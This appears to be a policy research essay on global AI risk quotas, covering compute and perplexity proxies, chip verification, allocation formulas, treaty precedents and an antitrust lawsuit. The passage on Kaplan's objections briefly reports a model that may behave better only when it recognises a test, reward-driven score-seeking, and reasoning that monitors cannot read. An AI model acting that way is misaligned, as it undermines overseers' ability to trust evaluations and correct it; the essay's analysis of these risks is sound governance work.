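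*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responds to OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on AI development. Kaplan discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, so bans at 10^27 would not have affected them. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, he also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in any one run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research.

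The law has the same problem. California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define frontier models, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10^25 for large developers. The EU's AI Act already uses 10^25, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise that to 10^26.

A state that wants its developers to succeed could resist every update to the exchange rate. If the rate stayed the same for a year while efficiency rose sixfold, every developer would appear to be within its quota, and no state would have inflated anything.

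A quota could cover all of a developer's research compute instead of single training runs. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This broader quota would cover more of their work, but it might not slow the improvement in algorithms much. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett catalogued 36 advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. The compute required for the resource-intensive advances doubles every year, yet he concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

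### What inspectors can check in 2026

Checking a compute quota involves finding the chips and working out what they are being used for. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job into watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if a treaty lowers its limit. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could track each new chip from the factory. As a last resort, they could cut the power to a known data centre.

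The main weakness in checking a national quota is that chips can be hidden in small sites. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), because such sites need unusually large cooling equipment. An automated classifier found every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

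An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at best. If training achieves 40 percent of that, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would complete about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, more than it took to train most of the 2026 Claude models. A site with 1,000 chips would reach Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit of 10^25 in nine or ten months. The shipping container would pass Scher and colleagues' limit in the same time.

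Deliberate concealment makes it even harder to tell whether a quota is too generous. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it located the data centres for only 15 percent. With better tracing, perhaps a million chips would still be unaccounted for. These estimates rely on public sources, so intelligence agencies may do better.

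For this reason, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, calls the low compute of recent models bad news for most agreements that rely on verifying compute. *AI 2040: Plan A*, for example, would publish new algorithms on the assumption that governments are watching every cluster large enough to use them. Another user replied that the disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models, and that the largest may have used more than 10^26 operations.

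For known data centres, Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which the developer keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The developer passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run. Inspectors with cameras could start counting chips immediately. Verifying the jobs is much harder, because it needs a data centre that rival governments trust with their secrets.

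Ansari rated 20 hardware-based methods as of April 2026. Inspections, power monitoring and cloud companies' billing records are ready to use. Software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, but only in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. The methods a treaty would need most, including tamper-resistant meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another 4 years for enough of the world's chips to have them. H100 chips already count the operations they perform, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, so a determined owner could probably tamper with them.

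Ansari found that the compute rules in the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures. No independent technical system existed to check them.

Most of this research is about catching a state or company that secretly breaks a ban. Quota inflation by a host state is a little different, since everyone would know about A1's main data centres. State A could still let A1 label a training run as customer service, or delay an inspection until the logs were gone. A compute quota therefore reduces the opportunities for inflation but doesn't remove them. Even a correct count of compute would leave out everything else that affects risk. It would stay the same, for example, if A1 halved its security spending.

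### The dispute over perplexity

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes measuring models more directly by their perplexity, which reflects how well they predict text they have not seen. If a model gives each correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. If the probability is one quarter, its perplexity is 4. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call the pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

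Perplexity has several advantages over compute as a proxy for capability. It accounts for better algorithms, since a model that predicts text well gets a low score however little compute was used to train it. It also stays informative at high levels of capability, whereas many tests stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI published perplexity figures for 13 of its models on text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A limit on compute would not detect such a change if it came from better algorithms.

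Kaplan calls the measure an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, for three reasons. The most persuasive is that it does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, which now account for much of what models can do. The table compares OpenAI models' log-perplexity with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
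|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The capability index also didn't speed up nearly as much in 2026 as perplexity improved, so a given fall in perplexity doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their models' perplexity worse than it needs to be. They could change the last stage of pretraining, add other training goals, or let the format of the test text differ from the format the model was trained on. None of these changes would have to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low perplexity. Developers have less incentive to make a model do worse on a broad capability index, because they would have to either sell a worse product or lie about it.

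Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks is more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by any means that work. As early evidence, he compares four Claude models that went through later training together. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. But Fable was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only under observation. Kaplan acknowledges this, as well as OpenAI's opposite concern that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning where monitors can't read it.

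Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between companies, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models both give the next word a probability of 1 in 16. A model that treats the word as one token has a perplexity of 16, while a model that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 4, has a perplexity of 4, even though both predict the word equally well. Measuring perplexity per character on a shared set of texts would remove this difference, and the AI Futures Project thinks a third party could easily assemble the texts.

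Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that pre-training perplexity can be gamed. Their example is a capable model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training goal is cheating or honest research. They also warn that developers would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so progress could jump once a limit was relaxed or broken. They still support a perplexity limit because it would slow development and people could improve it later.

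Their support depends on a reasonable third party applying the limit. Under two-level allocation, the auditor who decides whether A1 has gamed its score might work for State A. Governments would also disagree about which proxy to use. A compute charge favours developers with efficient algorithms, and a perplexity limit favours those that rely on reinforcement learning, so each government could sincerely argue for the proxy that undercounts the risk from its own leading developer.

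Every proxy here measures capability or an input to it, and a more capable model isn't always more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give at least as much attention to how much of the work of building new models AI does, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it, as to capability. Kaplan also wants to track several measures together. A combination would be harder to game, but someone would have to decide how to weight each measure, and a host state could choose weights that favour its own firms.

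### Errors that direct allocation would and would not remove

If a global body gave quotas straight to developers, it would face most of the same difficulties.

| Source of error | Under direct allocation |
|---|---|
| Nobody can observe the true probability | Remains |
| Assessors share a mistaken assumption | Remains, and may get worse |
| A developer hides evidence or games a proxy | Remains |
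| Better algorithms make a compute charge outdated | Remains |
| The host state blocks inspectors or helps hide chips | Remains |
| The host state picks a lenient assessor | Goes, if the global body appoints assessors |
| States estimate risk by different methods | Goes, if the global body uses one method |
| A state issues too many allowances | Goes |

Most of the errors that direct allocation would remove are ones that let a state favour its own firms. If A1 and B1 were equally dangerous, a single method would at least give them similar estimates, and State A could not halve A1's estimate by switching assessors.

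The drawback of a single method is that its mistakes affect everyone. Suppose each of the three states typically misjudges its developers' total risk by 20 percent, and is as likely to go too high as too low. If the states' errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the world total is typically wrong by about 130 units. If one global body makes a 20 percent error for all six firms, the total is wrong by 200 units. Separate national estimates are therefore better when the mistakes are honest. But if every state favours its own firms, the errors all go in the same direction and don't cancel out. If all three recorded 20 percent less risk than their firms imposed, the actual total would be 1,250 units when the reported total was 1,000.

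The host state's motives suggest that the second case is more likely, at least where there is a national champion. But the improvement would come from no longer relying on the host state's risk estimates, and a global body could do that while still letting states divide the quotas. If the body allocated quotas directly but used national regulators' risk estimates, State A could still halve the estimate for A1.

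## What would direct global allocation to developers require?

To allocate quotas directly to developers rather than through states, a global body would need the power to set a firm's quota, and to punish the firm for exceeding it, in a country whose government might object. The United States gave sulphur dioxide allowances directly to power plants, but it had a single federal agency and court system to enforce the scheme. The international bodies for aviation and seabed mining also set rules that affect companies, but they rely on states to enforce them. Developers could agree on limits among themselves without a global body, but American antitrust law may forbid it, and four subscribers are suing over an alleged agreement to slow down.

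### From the treaty to the firm

The argument for allocating directly to developers is that they control most of the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can look inside it, and whether the developer is willing or required to hold it back. A quota given to the developer affects those choices without relying on a government that may want the firm to win.

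The treaty would first have to fix the total budget and decide who may change it. If ministers could raise it by a simple vote, they could treat it as Europe's fisheries ministers treat catch limits. But the rules for counting risk against the budget would need frequent changes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties, including one draft that has governments meet at least once a year to revise its compute limit. Other researchers want a revision every couple of months. Ministers can't meet that often, so a global body would need staff who can change the rules without them. A treaty could let the staff tighten the rules but require a large majority of states to loosen them.

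The body would then need a register of developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects international governance to concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest companies, because frontier training needs huge, visible data centres. He also proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip its own identification number. This would help catch developers that failed to sign up. The register of developers would have to treat companies under common control as one developer, or a firm could split itself up to avoid the rules.

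Next comes the allocation rule. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want a permit system to make AI more energy-efficient and help smaller companies compete. Catastrophic risk isn't their main subject, but they describe two standard formulas that a global body could adapt. Under grandfathering, a firm's allowances depend on its past:

allowances = γ × past use

Here γ is a fraction below 1 that the regulator lowers over time. The alternative is a benchmark like the EU's for manufacturers, but applied to a firm's current output. Since nothing limits that output, the sum of the quotas can grow, and a global body would have to scale every quota down to fit the budget.

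Monitoring requires inspectors who answer to the global body, a way to measure how much of the risk budget each firm uses, and a rule for cases where the evidence is unclear. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British government's AI institute, which says that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Some of the proposals they review would therefore require developers to prove that a system is safe, rather than regulators to prove that it is dangerous. If five honest assessors put A1's risk anywhere between 125 and 500 units, the body could count the full 500 against A1's allocation until A1 supplied evidence for a lower figure, which would give A1 a reason to open its records.

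Finally, the body would have to be able to penalize the firm itself. Fines come too late if a single failure is irreversible, so the body's most useful power would be to stop a training run. Scholefield and colleagues propose letting a network of national safety institutes pause development, though a host state might still pressure its own institute. The body could also require a deposit in advance so that it could collect fines without the host state's help. Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit that a developer would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. The body could keep the deposit if the firm broke the rules.

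Belfield suggests a stronger sanction of making access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies worldwide, while the nuclear goods under export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Cutting off chips would hurt a developer that needs to expand, but would at first do little to one that already has data centres full of chips. It may also encourage developers to find ways to use fewer chips. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls pushed Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to find cheaper ways of training and running models.

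### What states and firms would still fight over

Governments would no longer set quotas, but they would bargain over the formula for setting them. The table applies two formulas to the example budget of 1,000 units. The first bases quotas on past risk and gives the six firms the same quotas as before. The second gives every firm an equal share. The last column shows the equal shares if B1 splits into two companies and the body counts them separately. Figures are rounded.

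| | By past risk | Equal per firm | Equal, after B1 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A's firms | 500 | 500 | 429 |
| State B's firms | 400 | 333 | 429 |
| State C's firm | 100 | 167 | 143 |
| World | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

State C would argue for equal shares and State B for past risk. State A gets 500 either way, but equal shares would cut A1's allocation from 250 to 167, so A1 would press its government to side with State B. Each of them could present its preferred formula as a matter of principle. The total is 1,000 in every column, so the world is no worse off whichever side wins, provided the risk estimates are right and the negotiators cannot change the total.

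### Sulphur dioxide: one agency and one legal order

Congress created the American sulphur dioxide programme in 1990 to reduce acid rain. The first phase began in 1995 and covered 263 generating units at 110 power plants, most of which burned coal. Congress listed each unit in the law beside its number of allowances. From 2000 the programme covered nearly all large fossil-fuel plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a basic formula for most of them:

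allowances = average yearly fuel use in 1985–87 × 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units

A plant whose fuel had supplied 10 trillion British thermal units of heat a year would get 12 million pounds, or 6,000 US tons.

Meters in the smokestacks recorded emissions, and the EPA kept an account for each plant. For each excess ton, a plant without enough allowances had to pay 2,000 dollars, adjusted for inflation, and give up one allowance from its next quota. Allowances mostly cost between 100 and 200 dollars in the 1990s, so it was far cheaper to comply, and almost every plant did.

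Companies and their representatives in Congress still lobbied over the shares. Plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio won 200,000 extra allowances a year during the first phase. For the second phase, Congress limited the basic allocations to 8.9 million a year, with a separate bonus pool of fixed size. If the formulas and special clauses exceeded that limit, the EPA had to reduce all the basic allocations proportionally. An AI treaty could copy this rule to protect its total. If the six firms won claims to 1,200 units from a total of 1,000, the body would multiply each claim by 1,000/1,200, and a claim of 250 would become 208.

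State governments also tried to interfere. Illinois passed a law that encouraged its power companies to keep burning local coal, and New York penalised its companies for selling allowances to states whose pollution drifted into New York. Federal courts struck down both laws. A global body would have no such courts to overrule State A if State A ordered A1 to ignore a quota. The precedent therefore supports the design of direct allocation much more than its feasibility between countries.

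The programme is still law in 2026, but it hardly limits anyone. Other pollution rules and the move away from coal have cut power plants' emissions from about 16 million tons in 1990 to less than 1 million, and allowances are almost worthless.

### Aviation: a global formula that states apply

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopted a scheme in 2016 to offset the growth in emissions from international flights. Airlines buy credits, each of which represents a tonne of emissions cut elsewhere. ICAO calculates a single percentage for the whole industry:

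growth factor = (industry emissions − baseline) ÷ industry emissions

Since 2024 the baseline has been 85 percent of the 2019 level. If emissions are back at the 2019 level, the growth factor is (100 − 85) ÷ 100, or 15 percent. An airline that emitted 2 million tonnes on covered routes would owe 300,000 credits.

The common percentage gives a government little room to set an easier target for its national airline. But the airline still reports to that government, which passes the figures to ICAO, tells the airline how many credits it owes, and decides the penalty if it doesn't comply. ICAO cannot fine an airline, and a state can notify ICAO that its rules differ from the standard. The United States started with a voluntary reporting programme for its airlines. An AI body that set quotas by formula but left penalties to host states would have the same weakness, since State A could announce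 A1's quota and then ignore any excess.

The scheme has also been slow to take effect. Airlines owed nothing for 2021 to 2023 because traffic was still recovering from the pandemic. About 130 states take part in the voluntary phase, which ends in 2026, but China, India, Brazil and Russia do not. Participation becomes compulsory in 2027 for states with a large share of air traffic. Airlines must hand in their first credits, covering 2024 to 2026, by January 2028, more than eleven years after governments adopted the scheme.

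### Seabed mining: a contract that needs a sponsor

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining of the ocean floor outside national waters. The Authority deals with companies more directly than ICAO does. It signs a contract with each one, can inspect its equipment, and can fine it or end the contract after serious breaches. The convention also provides a court for seabed disputes, and members must enforce its rulings as they would those of their own highest court. A similar clause in an AI treaty would, at least in principle, allow a penalty to be collected from A1's bank account in State A.

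A company needs a member state to sponsor it before it can apply for a contract, and the sponsor must have laws that make the company comply. This gives companies a reason to look for a lenient sponsor. In 2011 the court advised that rich and poor sponsors have the same basic duties of supervision, partly to discourage companies from doing this. A small state may still struggle to supervise a company with far more money and expertise.

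The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds exploration contracts through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsor. The Authority's members were due to finish rules for commercial mining in 2023, but they were still negotiating in early 2026. In April 2025 the company applied to the United States for a mining permit instead. The United States never joined the convention and has its own seabed mining law. President Trump had just ordered officials to speed up permits, and in January 2026 the American agency in charge simplified the process further by letting companies apply for exploration and mining together. A firm that dislikes a global body's terms can bypass it if one powerful state stays outside, and the United States is also home to most of the leading AI developers.

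| Scheme | Who sets a firm's share or duty | Who enforces it | Main weakness as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sulphur dioxide | Congress and the EPA | The EPA, through federal courts | It had one government behind it |
| Aviation offsetting | ICAO, by formula | The airline's home state | ICAO cannot punish airlines |
| Seabed mining | The Authority, by contract | The Authority and the sponsoring state | Non-members can issue their own permits |

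### Risk-weighted compute permits

Christoph's proposal of February 2026 is the most developed version of tradable permits for frontier AI. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute and signs of capability, and cap the compute available for them in a given period. Independent evaluators would then give each developer a risk multiplier:

permits needed = compute × risk multiplier

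Suppose, using invented figures, that a permit costs $1 million and covers 10^24 operations, and that A1 plans a run of 10^26. With a multiplier of 1, A1 needs 100 permits. Strong safeguards might lower the multiplier to 0.5 and the number of permits to 50, while weak ones might raise them to 2 and 200. Moving from 1 to 0.5 would save A1 $50 million, an incentive that a plain compute quota doesn't provide, and A1 could weigh that saving against the cost of better security and testing.

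The multiplier also makes the cap depend on the evaluators. With 1,000 permits, the world's developers could use 10^27 operations at a multiplier of 1 and twice as many at 0.5. The permitted risk stays the same if the safeguards really halve the risk per operation, but it doubles if the evaluators were too lenient and the safeguards have no effect. Christoph compares counting compute to measuring emissions at a smokestack. That comparison fits the compute count but not the multiplier, which requires the same uncertain judgements about risk as a budget in units of probability.

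For enforcement, Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties that make complying cheaper than cheating. If A1 could save 50 million dollars by hiding a run, and an audit had a 1 in 10 chance of finding it, the penalty would have to exceed 500 million dollars. That is feasible for an ordinary commercial run. But a developer that expected the run to give it a permanent lead would accept almost any fine, so the regulator would also need the power to stop the run.

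Christoph leaves open whether the regulator is national or global. He suggests that coalitions of countries recognise one another's audits, which would spare developers repeated inspections. But mutual recognition would bring back the host state's influence, because State B would have to accept a multiplier that State A's auditor had given A1. A single global evaluator would avoid this.

He would also sell permits at auction and spend the money on audits, infrastructure and safety work in countries that lack them. This would give states without a frontier developer a financial reason to support the scheme. The scheme would need a fixed formula for dividing the money, or governments would fight over that too.

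### OpenAI's proposal and the antitrust problem

Developers could also set limits without waiting for a treaty. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They said that the limits should evolve and that a developer should have to show "that sufficient safeguards are in place" before it passes each capability threshold.

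Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold in OpenAI's proposal would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind, and says that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But it doesn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. These are the parts of direct allocation that are hardest to supply. The proposal would also limit each developer's capability without limiting the number of developers or their total risk.

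An agreement among rivals may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to unreasonable restraints of trade. If our six firms privately agreed to keep to the quotas of the 1,000-unit budget, the world might be safer, but their customers could say that the firms had conspired to slow down improvements to their products.

Four subscribers made this argument in court on 18 September 2026. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow down, and want an injunction and triple damages. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Leaders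 of the other three companies responded in agreement the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies needn't wait for one, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

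*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept a company's right to slow down alone and do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They also point out in their complaint that Congress has passed no exemption and no agency has ordered the companies to slow down. Quotas set by a public body under a law would have a much stronger legal basis, since each firm would be obeying the law and would need no agreement with its rivals, but the United States would still have to pass that law.

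An exemption for private agreements looks unlikely under the current administration. Giving a personal view, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for an exemption from antitrust liability that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is broader than Amodei's narrow waiver. The administration objected that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competition.

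Many antitrust experts also oppose an exemption, for different reasons. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most respondents thought existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation but would welcome official guidance. Several preferred letters in which the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission gives its view of a planned agreement. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that reduce competition. Another mentioned a 1978 case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a defence for suppressing competition.

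Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. This is plausible for sharing test methods or information about dangerous flaws, but a joint limit on how fast rivals improve their products is much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids. Official letters describing the government's enforcement plans would give only partial protection, because they don't stop subscribers from suing. An American exemption wouldn't bind European or Chinese competition authorities.

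Suspicion of the companies' motives has some basis. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A common limit could preserve that lead. Public quotas based on past risk or compute could also preserve it, unless the allocation rule left room for newcomers.

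### Would host states consent?

The most serious objection to direct allocation is that the states with the leading developers would have to give up control over them. In 2012, the EU tried to make foreign airlines hold carbon allowances without their governments' consent, by extending its carbon market to all flights landing in or leaving the EU. China forbade its airlines to take part without permission. The United States passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply. Before the year ended, the EU suspended the rules for flights to and from other continents. It could have fined all of these airlines, but it backed down because their governments supported them.

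A global AI body would have less leverage than the EU. Supporters can reply that it would at least start with a treaty that host states had signed, and that a state that wants a lead over its rival may still accept limits that bind both. Belfield's chip restrictions could add pressure on states that refuse. But the United States and its allies control much of the chip supply chain, so the threat would work better against other states than against the United States. Belfield expected such institutions to take years or decades to build.

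EU governments eventually accepted a single cap, but they already shared courts, a legislature and a market, none of which the United States and China share.

Consent would be hardest to get for military and state-run projects. OpenAI describes the most capable systems as vital to countries' security. ICAO's founding treaty covers only civil aircraft, and an AI treaty might likewise leave out military work. Suppose State A's army trained its own models at a risk of 200 units. If the global body had given all 1,000 allowances to firms, the world's risk would be about 1,200. The body could reserve 200 allowances for state projects and give firms 800, but it would have to trust the army's account of its risk.

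Treating a state-run laboratory as another developer would be simpler, and the Seabed Authority already signs contracts with governments and state-owned companies as well as private ones. But a government that runs its own developer both receives the quota and controls the evidence, so for that project direct allocation would work much like a national share. The problem would grow if states took over more of frontier AI. One of Belfield's own proposals is a partnership in which the United States and its allies would eventually carry out frontier training with companies.

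### Firms that move or split

Direct allocation would weaken a firm's threat to move abroad. If C1's quota comes from the global body, C1 keeps the same quota when it moves from State C to State A, so threatening to leave would not win it a larger one.

A move to a state outside the treaty is harder to prevent. Members could refuse to supply the firm with chips or bar it from selling its models in their markets. ICAO's aviation scheme applies to routes between participating states and treats all airlines on a route alike, wherever they come from. Members of an AI treaty could similarly require an allowance for any frontier model offered to their citizens. This would hurt a developer that depends on foreign customers, but it would not affect a model used only inside the company or for a government outside the treaty.

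Christoph worries that developers will split their training into pieces that each fall below the threshold. If the rules cover only runs above 10^25 operations, A1 could split a run of 10^26 among 20 small companies, each using 5 × 10^24 and needing no permit. The body can prevent the simplest version of this by adding up the compute of all companies under common control and charging the yearly total instead of each run. Contracts between companies that look independent would be harder to detect, and inspectors would have to find out who paid for the chips and who received the finished model.

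### Who would control the centre?

Under two-level allocation, a developer has to lobby its own government, and success in State A does not change the quotas in State B. Lobbying a single global body could weaken the rules for everyone. The body would regulate a few very rich firms and depend on them for information, and it would probably hire experts who had worked for them or hoped to.

A global body that depended on permit auctions would have a financial interest in allowing training runs, because it would lose income if it decided that none was safe enough. The Seabed Authority has a similar interest in mining going ahead, since it collects fees from its contractors and would receive royalties from commercial mining. States could avoid this problem by funding the AI body through fixed contributions and sending any auction money elsewhere.

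Publishing the formula, every quota and the reasons for each change would make favours easier to notice, and rival developers would have good reason to look for them. In the sulphur dioxide programme, anyone could look up a plant's allowances and emissions. An AI body could publish the allowances but not all the evidence behind its risk estimates. Separate panels of assessors, chosen by lot from a pool that no single state controls, could review the confidential evidence. Rivals are also less likely to complain about a lenient rule that helps all of them. If the body adopted a method that undercounted every developer's risk, the six firms and their three host states would all gain in the short run, so objections would have to come from states with no developer.

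## Which mixed designs keep national control but limit inflation?

Fixing each state's total in advance limits quota inflation the most while still letting governments choose among their own firms. A state then cannot add allowances to the world's total, though it can still understate its developers' risk. Central review of national plans, common formulas, limits on single firms and certification of whole states each address part of the remaining problem. The closest thing to a trial was a US rule of January 2025 that limited exports of AI chips by country and by company. Chips going to approved companies did not count against the country limits, and the government began withdrawing the rule two days before companies had to comply.

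We test each design on the same case. State A has 500 allowances and wants to raise A1's quota from 250 to 300. If nothing stops State A, it leaves A2's quota at 150 and A3's at 100, so its total rises to 550 and the world's to 1,050.

### Fixed totals and reviewed plans

With fixed national totals, a treaty gives the three states 500, 400 and 100 allowances, and each government divides its share as it likes. A shared electronic registry can enforce the totals. If it creates exactly 1,000 numbered allowances, State A cannot hand out more than its 500. To give A1 its 300, State A has to take perhaps 30 from A2 and 20 from A3.

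The recorded world total stays at 1,000, but the real risk may still rise if A1's faster progress pushes B1 to take fewer safety precautions. The registry also cannot show whether State A has understated A1's risk.

Central review of national plans can address that problem. Each government submits its quotas and the method it used to estimate each firm's risk, and a global body can reject the plan. It would reject a plan for 550 at once. It could also reject a plan for 500 that relied on a lenient estimate for A1, although the European Commission's experience suggests it would need its own reliable data to do this well.

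The Commission's dispute with Poland showed that a lot depends on whether firms can use disputed allowances before a ruling. Stopping A1 until the body approves the plan would push State A to settle, but it would also give State B a reason to prolong the review if State B had a say in it. A compromise would let each state use 90 percent of its old quota during the review. State A would have 450, which would keep its firms working without making delay attractive.

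Rival governments should probably not hold the veto themselves. A review panel that decides by majority would be harder for one state to block, though the United States and China might refuse to give it power over their firms.

### Benchmarks and a limit on any one firm

Common benchmarks set national totals by formula instead of by bargaining. The global body uses the formula to calculate each firm's claim, then gives each state the sum of its firms' claims. As with the EU's benchmarks for manufacturers, a firm with better safeguards than the benchmark assumes would have allowances to spare, and one with worse safeguards would run short.

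Suppose the benchmark is one allowance for every 10^24 operations of past compute, and A1 used 2.5 × 10^26 in the base year. Its claim is 250. State A has two ways to raise it:

- It can argue for a more generous benchmark of 1.2 allowances. Every firm's claim then rises by a fifth, to a total of 1,200. If the body scales all claims back to fit the budget, A1 ends up with 250 again.
- It can report A1's past compute as 3 × 10^26. A1's claim becomes 300 and all the claims add up to 1,050. After scaling, A1 gets 286, State A's total is 524, State B drops from 400 to 381 and State C from 100 to 95.

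State A gains 24 allowances from the false report, but States B and C lose 24 between them, so they have good reason to check A1's records. Without the scaling step, they would lose nothing and the world's total would be 1,050.

The base year has to stay fixed, as it did in the American ozone rules. Otherwise, State A could subsidise A1's data centres now to get a larger total later. As with any fixed total, State A can still give A1 300 by taking 50 from A2 and A3.

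A ceiling on each firm's allowances prevents that. If no firm anywhere may hold more than 250 allowances, State A can move allowances between A2 and A3 but cannot add to A1's. The ceiling applies to the firm a government is most likely to favour. It also makes a merger less useful, because if A1 bought A2, the combined firm would still be limited to 250 allowances, not 400.

The ceiling has to be set as a number of allowances, not a percentage of the national total. A limit of half the national total would leave A1 at 250 but cut B1 to 200. C1 would get only 50, and the other 50 would go unused because C1 is State C's only developer.

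A ceiling alone doesn't protect the total. State A could leave A1 at 250, create a nominally independent company to do A1's work, and give it 50 more allowances. The ceiling therefore also needs a fixed national total and the same checks on common ownership that direct allocation needs.

### Certifying states and limiting their trade

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an international organisation that certifies states, leaving national regulators to deal with the firms. It would work in five steps:

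1. States agree on minimum safety standards. In one version, they would require licences for frontier models above a compute threshold such as 10^24 operations, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
2. National regulators apply the standards to their own firms.
3. The organisation checks whether each state has adopted the rules and can enforce them.
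4. Certified states refuse to import products that use AI from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to sell them specialised chips.
5. After a transition period, a state must write these trade limits into its own law to be certified itself.

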